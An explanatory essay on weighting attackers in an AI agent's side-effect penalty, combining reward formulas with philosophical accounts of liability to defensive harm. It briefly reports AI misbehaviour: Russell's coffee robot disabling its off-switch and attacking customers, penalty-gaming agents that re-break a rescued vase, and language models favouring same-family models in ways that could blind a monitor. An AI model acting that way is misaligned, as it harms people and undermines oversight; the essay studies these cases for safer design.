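# Excluding attackers from an AI's harm penalty: the model of liability to defensive harm

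## Why a penalty for harming others needs a rule about attackers

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent's actions leave other people worse off or with fewer options. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and over many trials settles on the behaviour that brings the highest reward. Anything the designer leaves out of the reward does not affect what the agent learns.

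Designers leave a great deal out of an AI's reward because people rarely state most of what matters to them. The standard illustration comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose lecture slides feature a robot with the single task of fetching coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is dead, so it disables its off-switch and then Tasers the other Starbucks customers. In an interview, transcribed in GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, he says that someone who asks for a coffee does not mean it as a life's mission, to be completed even if that means killing everybody else in the shop. The robot attacks the customers because they are in the way and its reward includes no penalty for removing them.

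A designer could try to add the missing items one by one. Quanta Magazine (2020) reports that for self-driving cars, the list of goals and preferences always turns out to be incomplete, and a car that follows the obvious rule of avoiding collisions may stop in a San Francisco street because of something like a blowing plastic bag. A side-effect penalty replaces the list with a general rule that penalizes the agent whenever somebody ends up worse off, so the designer no longer has to think of every vase and every customer.

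*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) defines bad side effects as those that impede the future wellbeing or agency of others. This builds on an earlier remark by Dario Amodei and colleagues that nobody needs to avoid a side effect everyone likes. In one of the paper's simulated kitchens, an agent rewarded only for its own salad leaves the fridge open and spoils the ingredients for the next cook. When its reward also includes the next cook's prospects, it learns to spend one extra step closing the door. Such penalties can work on more recent systems too, though they can also reduce useful help. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), when language-model agents were given an explicit penalty, the share of their favours that harmed an absent party fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks on which they did any favour fell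 from 77.5% to 70.5%.

### The intruder in the clinic

The discussion so far assumes that the other people aren't attacking anyone. Suppose instead that an AI agent runs a clinic's computer network, and somebody logs in and starts deleting patient records, including allergies, prescriptions and test results. The agent has four options. It can do nothing. It can end the session, so that the intruder loses a few minutes and whatever he had open. It can lock the account, so that he can't come straight back with the same password. Or it can wipe the machine he is working from, which would destroy his family photographs along with the tools of the attack. Assume for now that the agent knows exactly what is happening and that the intruder is doing it on purpose.

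Suppose the agent's penalty protects everybody equally, including the intruder. Every way of stopping him leaves him worse off or with fewer options, and so reduces the agent's reward. Whether the penalty also counts the patients' losses depends on the baseline, the state of the world against which the designer measures a loss. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the patients' losses never enter the penalty, because the records would have gone anyway. The penalty then discourages the agent from ending the session, though its ordinary reward for keeping the network in order may still be large enough to make it act.

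A baseline in which all the records are still intact works better, because the patients' losses then count no matter who caused them, and the agent has a reason to step in. But an intruder's losses count as much as a patient's. If three intruders go after one patient's file, their losses could outweigh hers just because there are more of them.

The quick fix is to leave the attacker out of the penalty, so that none of his losses count against the agent. This frees the agent to act, but it also makes the agent as indifferent to the intruder as it was to the coffee-shop customers, and that indifference was enough to cause the harm there. The penalty no longer gives the agent a reason to end his session rather than wipe his machine, and wiping it may well be the surer way to keep him off the network. The exclusion also has no time limit, so the agent could close his email account next week,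 long after the records are safe, if that slightly sped up some other part of its work. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that the caring coefficient, the number that sets how heavily a person's losses or gains count, could also be set to go beyond indifference, so that the agent deliberately makes people worse off.

The penalty should therefore protect the intruder less than it protects others, but it seems that it should still give him some protection. Moral philosophers have studied the corresponding problem about people for decades, and they begin by asking what happens to an attacker's rights.

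### Two ways to justify harming someone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes the standard view that killing and injuring people is wrong because they have stringent moral rights against it. Anyone who thinks defensive violence is sometimes permissible then has to explain why the attacker's right does not forbid it. Philosophers test their explanations on short invented cases, two of which matter most here.

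In a case called Murder, Attacker is trying to kill Victim because he is jealous of Victim's success, and he is fully to blame for it. Victim can save himself only by throwing a grenade that will kill Attacker. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists agrees that Victim may throw it. Counting lives can't explain why, since one person dies either way. The usual explanation is that Attacker has no right against being killed in these circumstances. He is *liable* to the harm, which means suffering it does not wrong him.

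In Trolley, a case Judith Jarvis Thomson developed in 1985 from an earlier one by Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley is heading for five innocent people. A bystander, Engineer, can turn it onto a side-track, where it will kill one man, Workman. Workman has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, so Engineer infringes that right if she turns the trolley. If anything justifies her, it is that the deaths she prevents are so much worse than the one she causes. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. It is stricter than a simple sum of harms and benefits, because Workman's right still counts even when it is overridden, so the good must exceed the harm by a wide margin.

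Because an equal penalty counts harm to Attacker and Workman at the same rate, it protects Attacker too much and Workman too little. In Murder, the two lives cancel out, so the agent has no more reason to save Victim than to spare Attacker. In Trolley, with the starting state as baseline, the agent would send the trolley at Workman to save two people, although the lesser-evil view permits this only when the difference in harm is much larger.

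The two justifications also differ in what the person harmed can claim. Attacker has no standing to complain about the grenade. If he survives, he has no claim to compensation, and he certainly may not fight back against Victim's defence. Workman, by contrast, still has his right when the trolley hits him, and most people accept that he or his family should receive compensation even though Engineer acted rightly.

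It is less clear whether Workman may fight back. Suppose he has a grenade of his own that would destroy the switch and kill Engineer before she can turn the trolley, so that it runs on into the five. Many people feel that he may throw it, and the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff agrees. Jeff McMahan, one of the main architects of the theory of liability, holds that Workman may not kill her, though he may save himself by harmlessly jamming the switch from a distance, even if the five then die. Helen Frowe holds that he may not even jam the switch. A claim to compensation does not settle the question, because someone can be owed compensation for a harm without being permitted to prevent it by force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of homeowners whose houses the state knocks down to build a road. The state owes them money, but it does not follow that they may stop the bulldozers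 by force.

Both justifications can apply to a single act. Suppose a nurse on the night shift uses the same account as the intruder, and the agent locks it, shutting her out of her patients' charts. The intruder's liability can justify the harm to him, but the harm to her needs a lesser-evil justification. Afterwards the clinic owes her an explanation and her access back, but it owes him nothing for the interrupted session. A designer therefore cannot exempt all the harm an action causes by labeling the action defensive. The exemption must apply to each person's losses separately, so that the penalty still counts the nurse's losses when it excludes the intruder's.

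Philosophers disagree about what liability is. Some think of it as forfeiture, meaning that Attacker had a right against being killed and lost it by attacking. Kaila Draper argues that our rights have built-in exceptions, so Attacker never had a right against being killed while making such an attack. Victor Tadros takes a broader view, on which being liable to a cost just means lacking a right against bearing it, for whatever reason. People are liable to pay taxes, for example, though they have forfeited nothing by misconduct. The choice between these accounts makes little difference for the intruder, since on all three some harm does not wrong him. It would matter if a designer took the broad view and stopped penalizing losses to people who had attacked nobody, which goes well beyond a rule about attackers.

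### Who the rule is for, and how far it goes

An unjust threat is a threat of harm to someone who is not liable to suffer it, such as the threat to the clinic's patients. A culpable attacker is blameworthy for posing an unjust threat, like an intruder who deletes the records out of spite. An innocent threat is someone who endangers another without being morally responsible for doing so, such as a receptionist thrown by an explosion against the switch that erases the server. A bystander, like the night nurse, has no causal part in the threat. Almost everyone treats the culpable attacker as liable and the bystander as not liable, but theories of liability disagree about the people in between, such as innocent threats.

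None of these philosophers was writing about reward functions, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues have no rule for attackers. Their closest example is an agent that builds a fence to stop a deer from eating the plants in a vegetable garden. They suggest that an agent could do this if it put a negative weight on things others might do that lead to outcomes it dislikes. The fence is a kind of defence, but it depends on what the agent dislikes and not on whether the deer threatens anyone's rights. They also note that separate caring coefficients make it possible to treat people differently, fairly or unfairly, but they leave open who should get a lower one. Applying liability to side-effect penalties is therefore this reference's own idea, and philosophers who support part of the theory have not necessarily endorsed the penalty modelled on it.

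A penalty is an imperfect substitute for a right, because a right blocks a harm unless something much weightier overrides it, whereas a penalty only counts against the harm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises against treating norm violations as deductions from reward because, if reward has no upper limit, the agent may find a violation that gains more than the deduction. Its design estimates reward and violations separately. A side-effect penalty lacks this separation, so even a well-drawn rule about attackers can only determine whose losses are penalized and by how much. For the nurse, the penalty would have to be large enough to stand in for the wide margin that a lesser-evil justification requires.

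Murder also does not show what Attacker is liable to when a shove would be enough to stop him. Victim has only a grenade, so the case shows that Attacker is liable to be killed when only killing him will save Victim. The agent in the clinic has milder options. If ending the session would have stopped the deletion for good and the agent wiped the machine anyway, Murder does not settle whether the agent wronged the intruder.

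One answer is that he lost all his protection when he attacked. Wiping the machine may still be bad, as pointless destruction generally is, but he has no complaint, and his photographs should not have counted in the penalty. The other answer is that he lost only as much protection as stopping him required. Interrupting his session then adds nothing to the agent's penalty, but destroying his photographs counts in full, as destroying the nurse's would. Philosophers disagree about which answer is right, and each side has cases that the other has trouble explaining. This is the central question for the designer.

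## How a penalty counts people, and three ways to leave an attacker out

A designer has to turn either answer into numbers before an agent can follow it. One version of the reward that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues built for their kitchen agent gives every person a separate weight.

### How the reward counts a person

The penalty is based mainly on a value function. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, and a person's value function V gives the total reward that person can expect from that state onwards. Suppose the next cook's V is 10 when the fridge is full and 4 when the food has spoiled. If an agent leaves the fridge open and the food spoils, the cook's V falls by 6. Since the agent can't be sure what other people want, the designer can supply several possible value functions for each person, each with a probability, and the agent uses the weighted average.

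While the agent works, it collects the reward for its own task, multiplied by its own coefficient α₁. When it finishes, in a final state s′, Equation 5 of the paper adds a sum over everyone:

γ × [α₁V₁(s′) + α₂V₂(s′) + α₃V₃(s′) + …]

Here V₂(s′) is how well things stand for person 2 at the end, and α₂ is person 2's caring coefficient. The first term covers the agent's own future. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

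Everyone else in this set-up waits until the agent has finished, so nobody can attack anyone while it works. In a 2021 preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a version for people who act at the same time as the agent, which adds their weighted rewards at every step. The weight, or caring coefficient, sets how many of its own points the agent will give up for each point somebody else gains. In one of their experiments with this version, two agents need the same key to make a box. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so it starts returning the key once its coefficient for the second passes 1/90. When the coefficient is above 1, the first agent also lets the second use the key first, giving up 8 points so that the second gains 8.

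The garden experiment in the 2022 paper gives two people different coefficients. Three agents want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses a garden belonging to agent 2, who loses 20 points when somebody walks through it. Only agent 1 learns, and its coefficients for itself and agent 3 are always 1. It walks through the garden when its coefficient for agent 2 is 0, and goes around when that coefficient is 1. When the coefficient is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps everyone out, so agent 3 has to take the longer path too.

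The exchange rate explains why the fence appears only when the coefficient is 10. Without the fence, agent 3 would cross the garden. At a coefficient of 1, preventing that is worth at most 20 points to agent 1, much less than the points lost by building the fence. At 10, it is worth up to 200. Like the deer in the paper's other fence example, agent 3 is about to damage somebody's garden when the fence blocks its way. But agent 3's coefficient stays at 1, so its extra steps count against building the fence just as an innocent walker's would.

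Agent 1 pays for the fence because Equation 5 counts gains as well as losses, and agent 2 is better off with a fence than without one. A side-effect penalty counts only losses. To get this, Equation 4 replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), the smaller of the person's value at the end and their value in the starting state s₀. If the cook starts at 10 and ends at 4, the smaller number is 4, which is 10 minus the loss of 6. If the cook ends at 12, the smaller number is still 10, and the agent gets no credit for the improvement. In general:

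min(V(s′), V(s₀)) = V(s₀) − max(V(s₀) − V(s′), 0)

The last term is the loss, with any gain counted as zero. The agent can't change V(s₀), because the starting state comes before its first action. Once it finishes, it can have raised this part of its reward only by keeping the loss small. Equation 4 therefore works as a penalty on loss, although it looks like a bonus. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) makes the same conversion for its own penalty, in settings where each action has only one possible outcome.

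Equation 4 has one coefficient for everybody, and Equation 5 has separate coefficients but also rewards gains. A rule about attackers needs separate coefficients and losses only. Joining the two is a step taken here, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not take:

penalty = the sum, over everyone else, of αᵢ × Lᵢ, where Lᵢ = max(Bᵢ − Vᵢ(s′), 0)

Lᵢ is person i's loss and Bᵢ is that person's value at the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) had already described a general family of penalties that add up weighted differences in value and can ignore gains, so this penalty is a small step from that work. The values in the paper's examples belong to the agent's own possible goals, whereas here they belong to people. Because each person has a separate term, the agent cannot offset the intruder's loss by benefiting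 the nurse.

### Why a penalty gives no reason to rescue anyone

The result now depends on the baseline. In a simulated sushi restaurant, Krakovna and colleagues found a problem with what seems the natural choice, the starting state. A dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent can get to its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting state as baseline, two of the three kinds of penalty they compared led the agent to take the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the dish, the agent can never get back to a state that contains it, and these penalties count that against the agent even though the customer caused it.

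They call this interference. The remedy is an inaction baseline, which compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is not penalized for it. When Krakovna and colleagues reused the restaurant example in 2020 with a different penalty, the agent interfered once per episode without an inaction baseline and never with one. A version that estimated the penalty with a neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

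However, a rescue is also interference, and the same baseline keeps the patients' lost records out of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues accept this in their 2020 paper. They write that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but the agent does not cause those outcomes, so they "don't count as side effects".

They formally test for an interference incentive by setting the task reward to zero and asking whether the agent could then do better than by following the default course of action. They prove that their penalty never creates such an incentive when each action has only one possible outcome. If the default is to do nothing, a penalty that passes this test cannot give the agent a reason to rescue anyone. An agent with only this penalty to go on can never do better by saving the patients' records than by leaving them to the intruder.

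In the joined formula, L is zero for every patient under this baseline and positive for the intruder, so the formula penalizes only the rescue. Leaving the intruder out removes this penalty but gives the agent no reason to step in. That reason has to come from the agent's task or from a term that counts the patients' gains, as Equation 5 does.

A designer could go back to a baseline in which the records are intact. Each patient's B must then be the value of having the records, with no allowance for the attack, because if V at the start already predicts that the records will disappear, there is no loss left to count. But such a baseline gives the agent a reason to step in whenever anyone leaves anyone else worse off, including when a customer takes the last dish that another customer wanted. Separating these cases requires the information that the patients have a right to their records and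 the second customer had no right to the dish, which no choice of baseline supplies.

### After the attack is over

An inaction baseline can also give an agent a reason to undo what it has done. In another of the 2018 experiments, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under several of the penalties with this baseline, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for the difference until it causes the vase to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. It could also happen in the clinic. After the agent locks the account, the intruder remains worse off than if the agent had done nothing, so the agent can lower its penalty by letting him back in to finish.

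The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for locking the account and gains nothing by reversing it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline so that each effect counts only once and inaction carries no penalty.

But in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues argued against the stepwise baseline, using the example of an agent that opens a door to leave the house. If it doesn't close the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. A locked account works the same way. The agent is penalized for a permanent lock when it locks the account, so the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to unlock the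 account once the danger has passed. The other baseline rewards the agent for restoring the intruder's access too early.

### How recent designs count hostile people

Some recent work protects people's power to act without taking into account what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that tries to preserve and increase this power, and they derive the objective from explicit axioms in a later paper. They measure power in bits. A person who can bring about any one of k goals for certain has log₂k bits, so two goals make 1 bit and four make 2. At each moment, the agent adds up 2^(−ξI) for everyone, where I is a person's power, and tries to keep the total low. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the agent favours people with little power. At ξ = 1, a person with no choice adds 1 to the total, a person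 with 1 bit adds ½, and a person with enormous power adds almost nothing.

The later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), includes an axiom called anonymity, under which the total may depend on how many people have each amount of power but not on who they are. This leaves no room for an exception for attackers. The paper does not discuss this case, but the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an attacker and his victim have 1 bit of power each and one of them is about to lose it. A person with 1 bit adds ½ to the total and a person with none adds 1, so the total is 1½ whichever of them loses, and the agent has no preference. With two attackers and one victim, stopping both attackers gives 1 + 1 + ½ = 2½, while letting them succeed gives ½ + ½ + 1 = 2. The agent prefers the lower total, so it lets them succeed. If only power at the moment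 of attack counts, the same happens whenever such attackers outnumber their victims. The full objective also looks ahead, however, which would give the agent a reason to stop attackers who would go on to disempower other people.

This objective gives a very powerful attacker less protection because of his power, and a peaceful person with the same power gets no more. Heitzig and Potham hypothesize that their agent would be even less willing to give someone the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves. They leave people's influence over each other's power for future work, and a theory of attackers would have to be part of that work.

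*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces a fixed penalty strength with one that adjusts as the agent runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. The penalty strength determines how much the whole penalty counts against the task, but a designer still has to decide how much each person counts within the penalty.

Unequal weights can also appear without anyone choosing them. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the language models Claude and Gemini show more regard for the welfare of models from their own family than for the welfare of other models. The paper warns that a model used for monitoring might play down or ignore problems because of who is involved. A monitor with this bias could overlook an attack by a related model but react strongly to the same attack by an unrelated one. Giving attackers less weight is defensible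 only if the reduction depends on what they are doing, and a designer would have to check that the agent applies it that way.

### Separating the payoff of the attack from other losses

Before deciding how much of an attacker's loss to leave out, a designer has to remove the part that is just disappointment at failing, which no design should count. The intruder wants the records gone, and his value function includes this wish, so he loses value when the agent stops him. The more he wants to hurt the patients, the greater this loss, so a penalty that counts everyone equally protects a spiteful attacker more than a half-hearted one.

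He has no right to this payoff. If the agent had moved the records to a safe server the night before, the intruder would have opened an empty folder. He would have lost only what he hoped to gain from the attack, and nobody would have wronged him. He also has no right to a fee that somebody promised him for the deletion.

His other losses, including the work he had open, the use of his machine and his photographs, are harms that the defence does to him. The lost payoff is only what he would have lost if the attack had failed by itself, without anyone touching him or his property. This split translates the theory of rights into the terms of the penalty, and it appears in neither literature.

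The designer can make the split without breaking up the intruder's value function, by changing his baseline so that B is his value in a world where the attack fails by itself. The payoff then no longer counts, and the harm H is whatever he loses compared with that world. The AI also no longer has a reason to let him back in to finish the attack, because the successful attack is no longer the standard of comparison. It still has a reason to restore his ordinary access when the danger is over, provided that the penalty still counts H and compares final states. Everyone else keeps their usual baseline.

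### Three formulas

Let α be the coefficient for each person who is not attacking anyone. The three designs differ only in how much harm to an attacker adds to the penalty.

| Design | What the attacker's harm adds |
|---|---|
| Full exclusion | 0 |
| Reduced weight | w × α × H, where w is between 0 and 1 |
| Bounded exemption | α × (H − E), where E is the exempt part of H |

Full exclusion gives the attacker a coefficient of 0, the same as agent 2 had when agent 1 walked through the garden. Agent 1 went that way because it was shorter, not because it had anything against agent 2. An older experiment shows what can happen when the one given no weight is also dangerous. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) simulated a robot and a cat that could each harm the other by colliding. A selfishness setting determined how much weight the robot gave to the cat's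 interests, with full selfishness giving them none. The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often and found it easier to survive, because a harmed cat left the room and the cat was the only danger. The less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually found a way to survive without harming the cat. A robot that gave the cat no weight had no reason to learn to dodge it when getting rid of it was easier.

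A reduced weight leaves the agent some reason to prefer the milder defence. But w discounts all the attacker's losses, including those that do nothing to stop him. If w × α is below 1/90, the agent will make him lose 90 points to save itself 1, as the first agent did when it walked off with the key. Harm needed to stop him still adds to the penalty, and it adds up across attackers, so a weight low enough to let the agent stop a hundred intruders may give a single intruder hardly any protection.

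Under the bounded exemption, necessary and proportionate defence incurs no penalty, and any further harm counts at the full rate. E is the part of the attacker's actual harm that he would also have suffered from such a defence. If the agent wipes the machine when ending the session would have been enough, E covers only the harm from the interrupted session. E must not be a fixed amount, because the agent could then end the session with little harm and use the remainder to close the intruder's email account next week. Calculating E requires judging how much harm is proportionate and which available defence is necessary, so this design needs far more information than the other two.

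A fixed allowance would also let the formula go below zero. If the agent could exempt 10 points of harm and had caused only 3, then H − E would be −7, and subtracting this negative penalty would reward the agent for the defence. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' warning about hostile coefficients applies most directly to a designer who deliberately sets a coefficient below zero, perhaps to deter attackers. The agent would then have a reason to wipe an attacker's machine even after he had given up. In the preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also point out that people's rewards may be on very different scales, so equal coefficients may not protect people equally. A w of ½ might therefore protect one attacker quite well and another hardly at all.

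All three formulas depend on a decision about who is attacking. A mistake is most serious under full exclusion: if the agent mistakes a night nurse for the intruder, she loses all her protection. Under the bounded exemption, she is still protected against anything worse than the defence a real intruder would have called for.

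## What makes someone liable to defensive harm

All three designs give an attacker less protection than other people, so the agent needs a test for who counts as an attacker. Philosophers have proposed four main tests of liability. They give the same result for the intruder who deletes records out of spite, but different results for people who endanger others by accident, by honest mistake, or without doing anything.

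### Five people who endanger someone

Philosophers compare Attacker, the jealous would-be killer in Murder, with four people who are not to blame.

Driver maintains her car and always drives carefully, but a freak event sends it out of control. It will kill a pedestrian unless the pedestrian blows it up with Driver inside. Homeowner has seen on the news that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's identical twin, who doesn't know about the escape, rings her doorbell to ask for a phone after his car breaks down nearby. She mistakes him for his brother and aims her shotgun at him. Caller is about to make an ordinary phone call, unaware that a terrorist has rigged his phone so that the call will set off a bomb and kill someone. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, the wind blows Falling Person down a well. She will survive the fall but crush the man trapped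 at the bottom, unless he vaporizes her with a ray gun.

In each case, assume that killing the person is the only way to save the victim, who has done nothing wrong. If the person is not liable, killing them may still be justified on other grounds, such as a permission to favour one's own life.

Liability also differs from desert, as McMahan (2005) points out in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody needs to die. Liability gives no such reason, so it can't justify giving an attacker a negative coefficient in the harm penalty.

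### The culpability account

The legal theorist Kimberly Ferzan holds that someone who poses an unjust threat is liable only if she is to blame for it. Murder supports this view best, because Attacker seems to lose his protection through his malice. On Ferzan's view, the other four keep their protection because they aren't to blame. Driver took every reasonable precaution, Homeowner had good evidence for her mistake, Caller had no idea what his phone would do, and Falling Person isn't acting at all.

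The main argument for the account is that it seems unfair to take away someone's protection for doing what morality allowed. The usual complaint is that it protects too many people at their victims' expense. The twin on the doorstep has only rung the bell, but if Homeowner isn't liable, the twin wrongs her by shooting first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people find it implausible that victims in such cases may not defend themselves, and if they may, their attackers' liability looks like the natural explanation.

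Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, challenges the argument from fairness with the example of an injured walker. The walker is losing blood and breaks into an empty cabin to bandage his wounds and call for help. He acts rightly, yet he owes the owner for the broken window and the bandages, because it would be even less fair to leave the owner with the cost. So a person who has met all his moral obligations can still be liable to bear a cost.

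Ferzan's side can reply that paying afterwards is different from being stopped by force, since the owner may not keep the walker out. But according to Bazargan, the owner may not do so because the walker would die, and saving his life is what justifies the break-in. Charging him later is compatible with that justification. Driver has no comparable justification for running over a pedestrian, so the cabin example does not show that it would be wrong to stop her.

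### The causal account

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that neither blame nor action is necessary for liability. Falling Person has no right to kill the man in the well. Thomson infers from this that Falling Person has a duty not to kill him, and that if she lands on him she fails in this duty and violates his right not to be killed. Because she will violate that right unless he kills her, she has no right that he not kill her. The same reasoning makes all five people liable.

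The account is strongest in the Falling Person case. Most people think the man in the well may use his ray gun, and Thomson can explain this without a separate justification for innocent threats.

Her critics object that a falling stone has no right to kill anyone either, yet nobody thinks stones have duties. In McMahan's view, a boulder or a charging tiger can harm you without wronging you, and the same is true of a person thrown off a cliff, because moral duties constrain people only through their responsible choices. He adds that no legal rule of compensation is strict enough to make the falling person pay if she merely breaks your leg.

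Thomson could reply that only moral agents have duties, which excludes stones. A moral agent can also fail in a duty without choosing to, as when someone forgets a lunch she promised to attend. Helen Frowe raises a harder objection. Suppose somebody maliciously blocks your only way out of a burning building. He seems liable to defensive harm. But if agency makes no difference to whether someone violates a right, a person who blocks your way innocently must be liable too, and Thomson herself says that you may not harm the innocent person.

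Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, argues that Falling Person has the same protection as a bystander. In his first case, a runaway trolley will run you over unless you destroy it with a grenade, but the blast would also kill an innocent person lying beside the track. He thinks you may not throw the grenade, and that putting the person inside the trolley should make no difference. If you may not destroy a trolley with someone trapped inside it, he asks how you could be permitted to destroy a falling body that is itself the danger.

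The first step is the weak point, because some people would allow the grenade when the death beside the track is only a side effect. Otsuka adds a case of Thomson's in which a subway train is coming towards you and the only refuge is a small alcove, where you would crush the man already inside to death. That seems plainly wrong, and Otsuka can find no relevant difference between crushing this man and vaporizing Falling Person. The philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that there is one, because the man has a claim to the space you want to take, whereas vaporizing Falling Person takes nothing of hers that you need. Otsuka replies that nobody acquires a public alcove by getting there first, and that what protects the man is his right not to be crushed. If Otsuka is right, Thomson must permit both killings or neither.

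### The responsibility account and the moral gamble

McMahan and Otsuka defend a middle position. A person is liable if she is morally responsible for an unjust threat through an objectively unjustified action, whether or not she is to blame. To be responsible, she must be of sound mind, in control of what she does, and aware that it is dangerous, according to Otsuka's conditions as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Driver and Homeowner meet these conditions, so they are minimally responsible threateners, people who bear some responsibility for an unjust threat but are not to blame for it. Caller, Falling Person, and someone who attacks during a temporary delusion do not meet them.

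The account is most convincing when someone deliberately uses force because of a mistaken belief. In Otsuka's example, you hold out your hand to a foreign dignitary at a reception, and somebody projects a lifelike hologram of a pistol onto it. The dignitary, who is used to threats on her life, calmly draws a gun to shoot you. She is not to blame, but she knows that shooting people is dangerous and has chosen to do it. It seems fairer for her to be harmed as a result of the mistake than for you to be.

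McMahan extends this argument to Driver. She chose to drive for her own purposes, knowing there was a tiny risk that she would lose control of the car and kill somebody. She has now lost control, and either she or the pedestrian must die. Driver should bear the harm because she exposed other people to danger by driving. The pedestrian could also have avoided the accident by staying at home, but her walk did not endanger anyone else.

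Otsuka describes this as a moral gamble and compares it with Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck in the theory of distributive justice. Someone who buys shares and loses money has bad option luck, because she accepted a risk she could have declined, while someone hit by a meteorite has bad brute luck. It isn't unfair to leave people with the results of their own gambles, and Otsuka thinks this also holds when the stake is a person's right not to be killed.

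McMahan admits that the difference between Driver and the pedestrian is slight. It determines who should bear the harm only because the harm can't be divided. If the pedestrian could save herself by leaving them both with minor injuries, she might have to do that instead of killing Driver. Defenders in philosophical examples rarely have this option, but an agent running a computer network often will. It can slow down two departments for an hour instead of shutting one out for a day. Where harm can be shared, the argument doesn't justify removing all of a minimally responsible person's protection.

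Seth Lazar objects that taking an ordinary risk and having bizarre bad luck is too weak a reason to lose a right as important as the right not to be killed. He also doubts that Driver and the pedestrian differ in the way the argument requires. Anyone who walks beside a road can foresee that a car might go out of control, so both are responsible for somebody now having to die. On this view, a coin toss could decide which of them dies.

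Bazargan answers the doubt about the pedestrian by moving the accident to a poor village where cars hardly ever come. There are many villagers and one car, so the driver's chance of hitting somebody is much greater than any one villager's chance of being hit. This shows that, in some places, the driver takes a serious gamble that someone out walking does not. On a busy street the pedestrian's risk is larger, so the argument has to rely on McMahan's point that she imposes no comparable danger on the driver.

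Another of McMahan's examples suggests that the gamble matters less than it first seemed. Suppose the runaway car threatens another motorist instead of a pedestrian. Both motorists chose to impose the same risk on other people, yet most people think that only the one who has lost control is liable. McMahan concludes that causing the threat is necessary for liability. But this means that equal gambles can leave one person liable and the other fully protected, purely because of luck. Someone who accepts the comparison with gambling will say that equal bets can turn out differently. That reply works less well against Lazar's complaint about flimsy reasons, because nobody who drives to the cinema thinks she is staking her life on the trip.

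The Homeowner case raises a separate problem, since people can usually decline a gamble. Ferzan points out that Homeowner would also have been gambling with her own life if she had not defended herself. Bazargan replies that gambling with your own life is different from gambling with someone else's to protect yourself. This reply works when only Homeowner seems to be in danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a variant in which the escaped man is a notorious child-killer, and all her evidence indicates that he will murder her child unless she uses force. Parents plausibly have a duty to act on such evidence. Declining the risk would have meant gambling with the child's life, so it is much less clear that she should be liable for taking a risk she was not free to refuse.

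### How small a risk is enough

On the responsibility account, Driver is liable and Caller is not, although both caused the danger through a free and blameless choice. McMahan had earlier held that anyone who causes harm through voluntary action is at least slightly responsible for it. Because of the rigged phone case, he now thinks the harm must also be foreseeable, and Caller had no reason to expect that pressing a button would kill someone.

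But a phone could be rigged, just as a well-kept car could fail. Driver's chance of killing someone was tiny, and Caller's was even smaller. If the two differ only in degree, a very small difference in probability decides whether someone keeps all their protection against being killed or loses it. McMahan does not say how probable the harm must be. He relies instead on types of activity. Driving is known to endanger other people, whereas phoning isn't.

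Sorting activities by type causes problems, some of which McMahan describes himself. Going out in public is a risky activity in this sense, because someone with flu but no symptoms can pass it to a baby or a frail old person, who may die. It would be absurd if people became liable to defensive killing just by living ordinary lives. Having a good reason to take the risk doesn't provide a clear limit either. Most people are reluctant to say that an ambulance driver on her way to an accident is liable when her vehicle goes out of control. But many cases fall between hers and that of someone driving to the cinema, such as taking a child to the doctor, taking a dog to the vet, or going to read a paper at a philosophy colloquium. McMahan finds no principled place to draw the line, and he counts the ambulance driver as liable too.

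Otsuka defends the distinction by arguing that choosing a restaurant table isn't the same as betting everything on a roulette wheel, even though a meteorite might land on the table. He also appeals to Bernard Williams's remark that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will regret it in a way that even a spectator in the cab will not. Otsuka thinks the same degree of regret would be out of place for Caller. These points make it plausible that the two cases differ, but they don't show that the difference is large enough to decide who may be killed, and someone can appropriately regret causing harm without being liable. McMahan concedes that most people's intuitions about Driver are weak, so he would rather use a theory to decide the case than test a theory against it.

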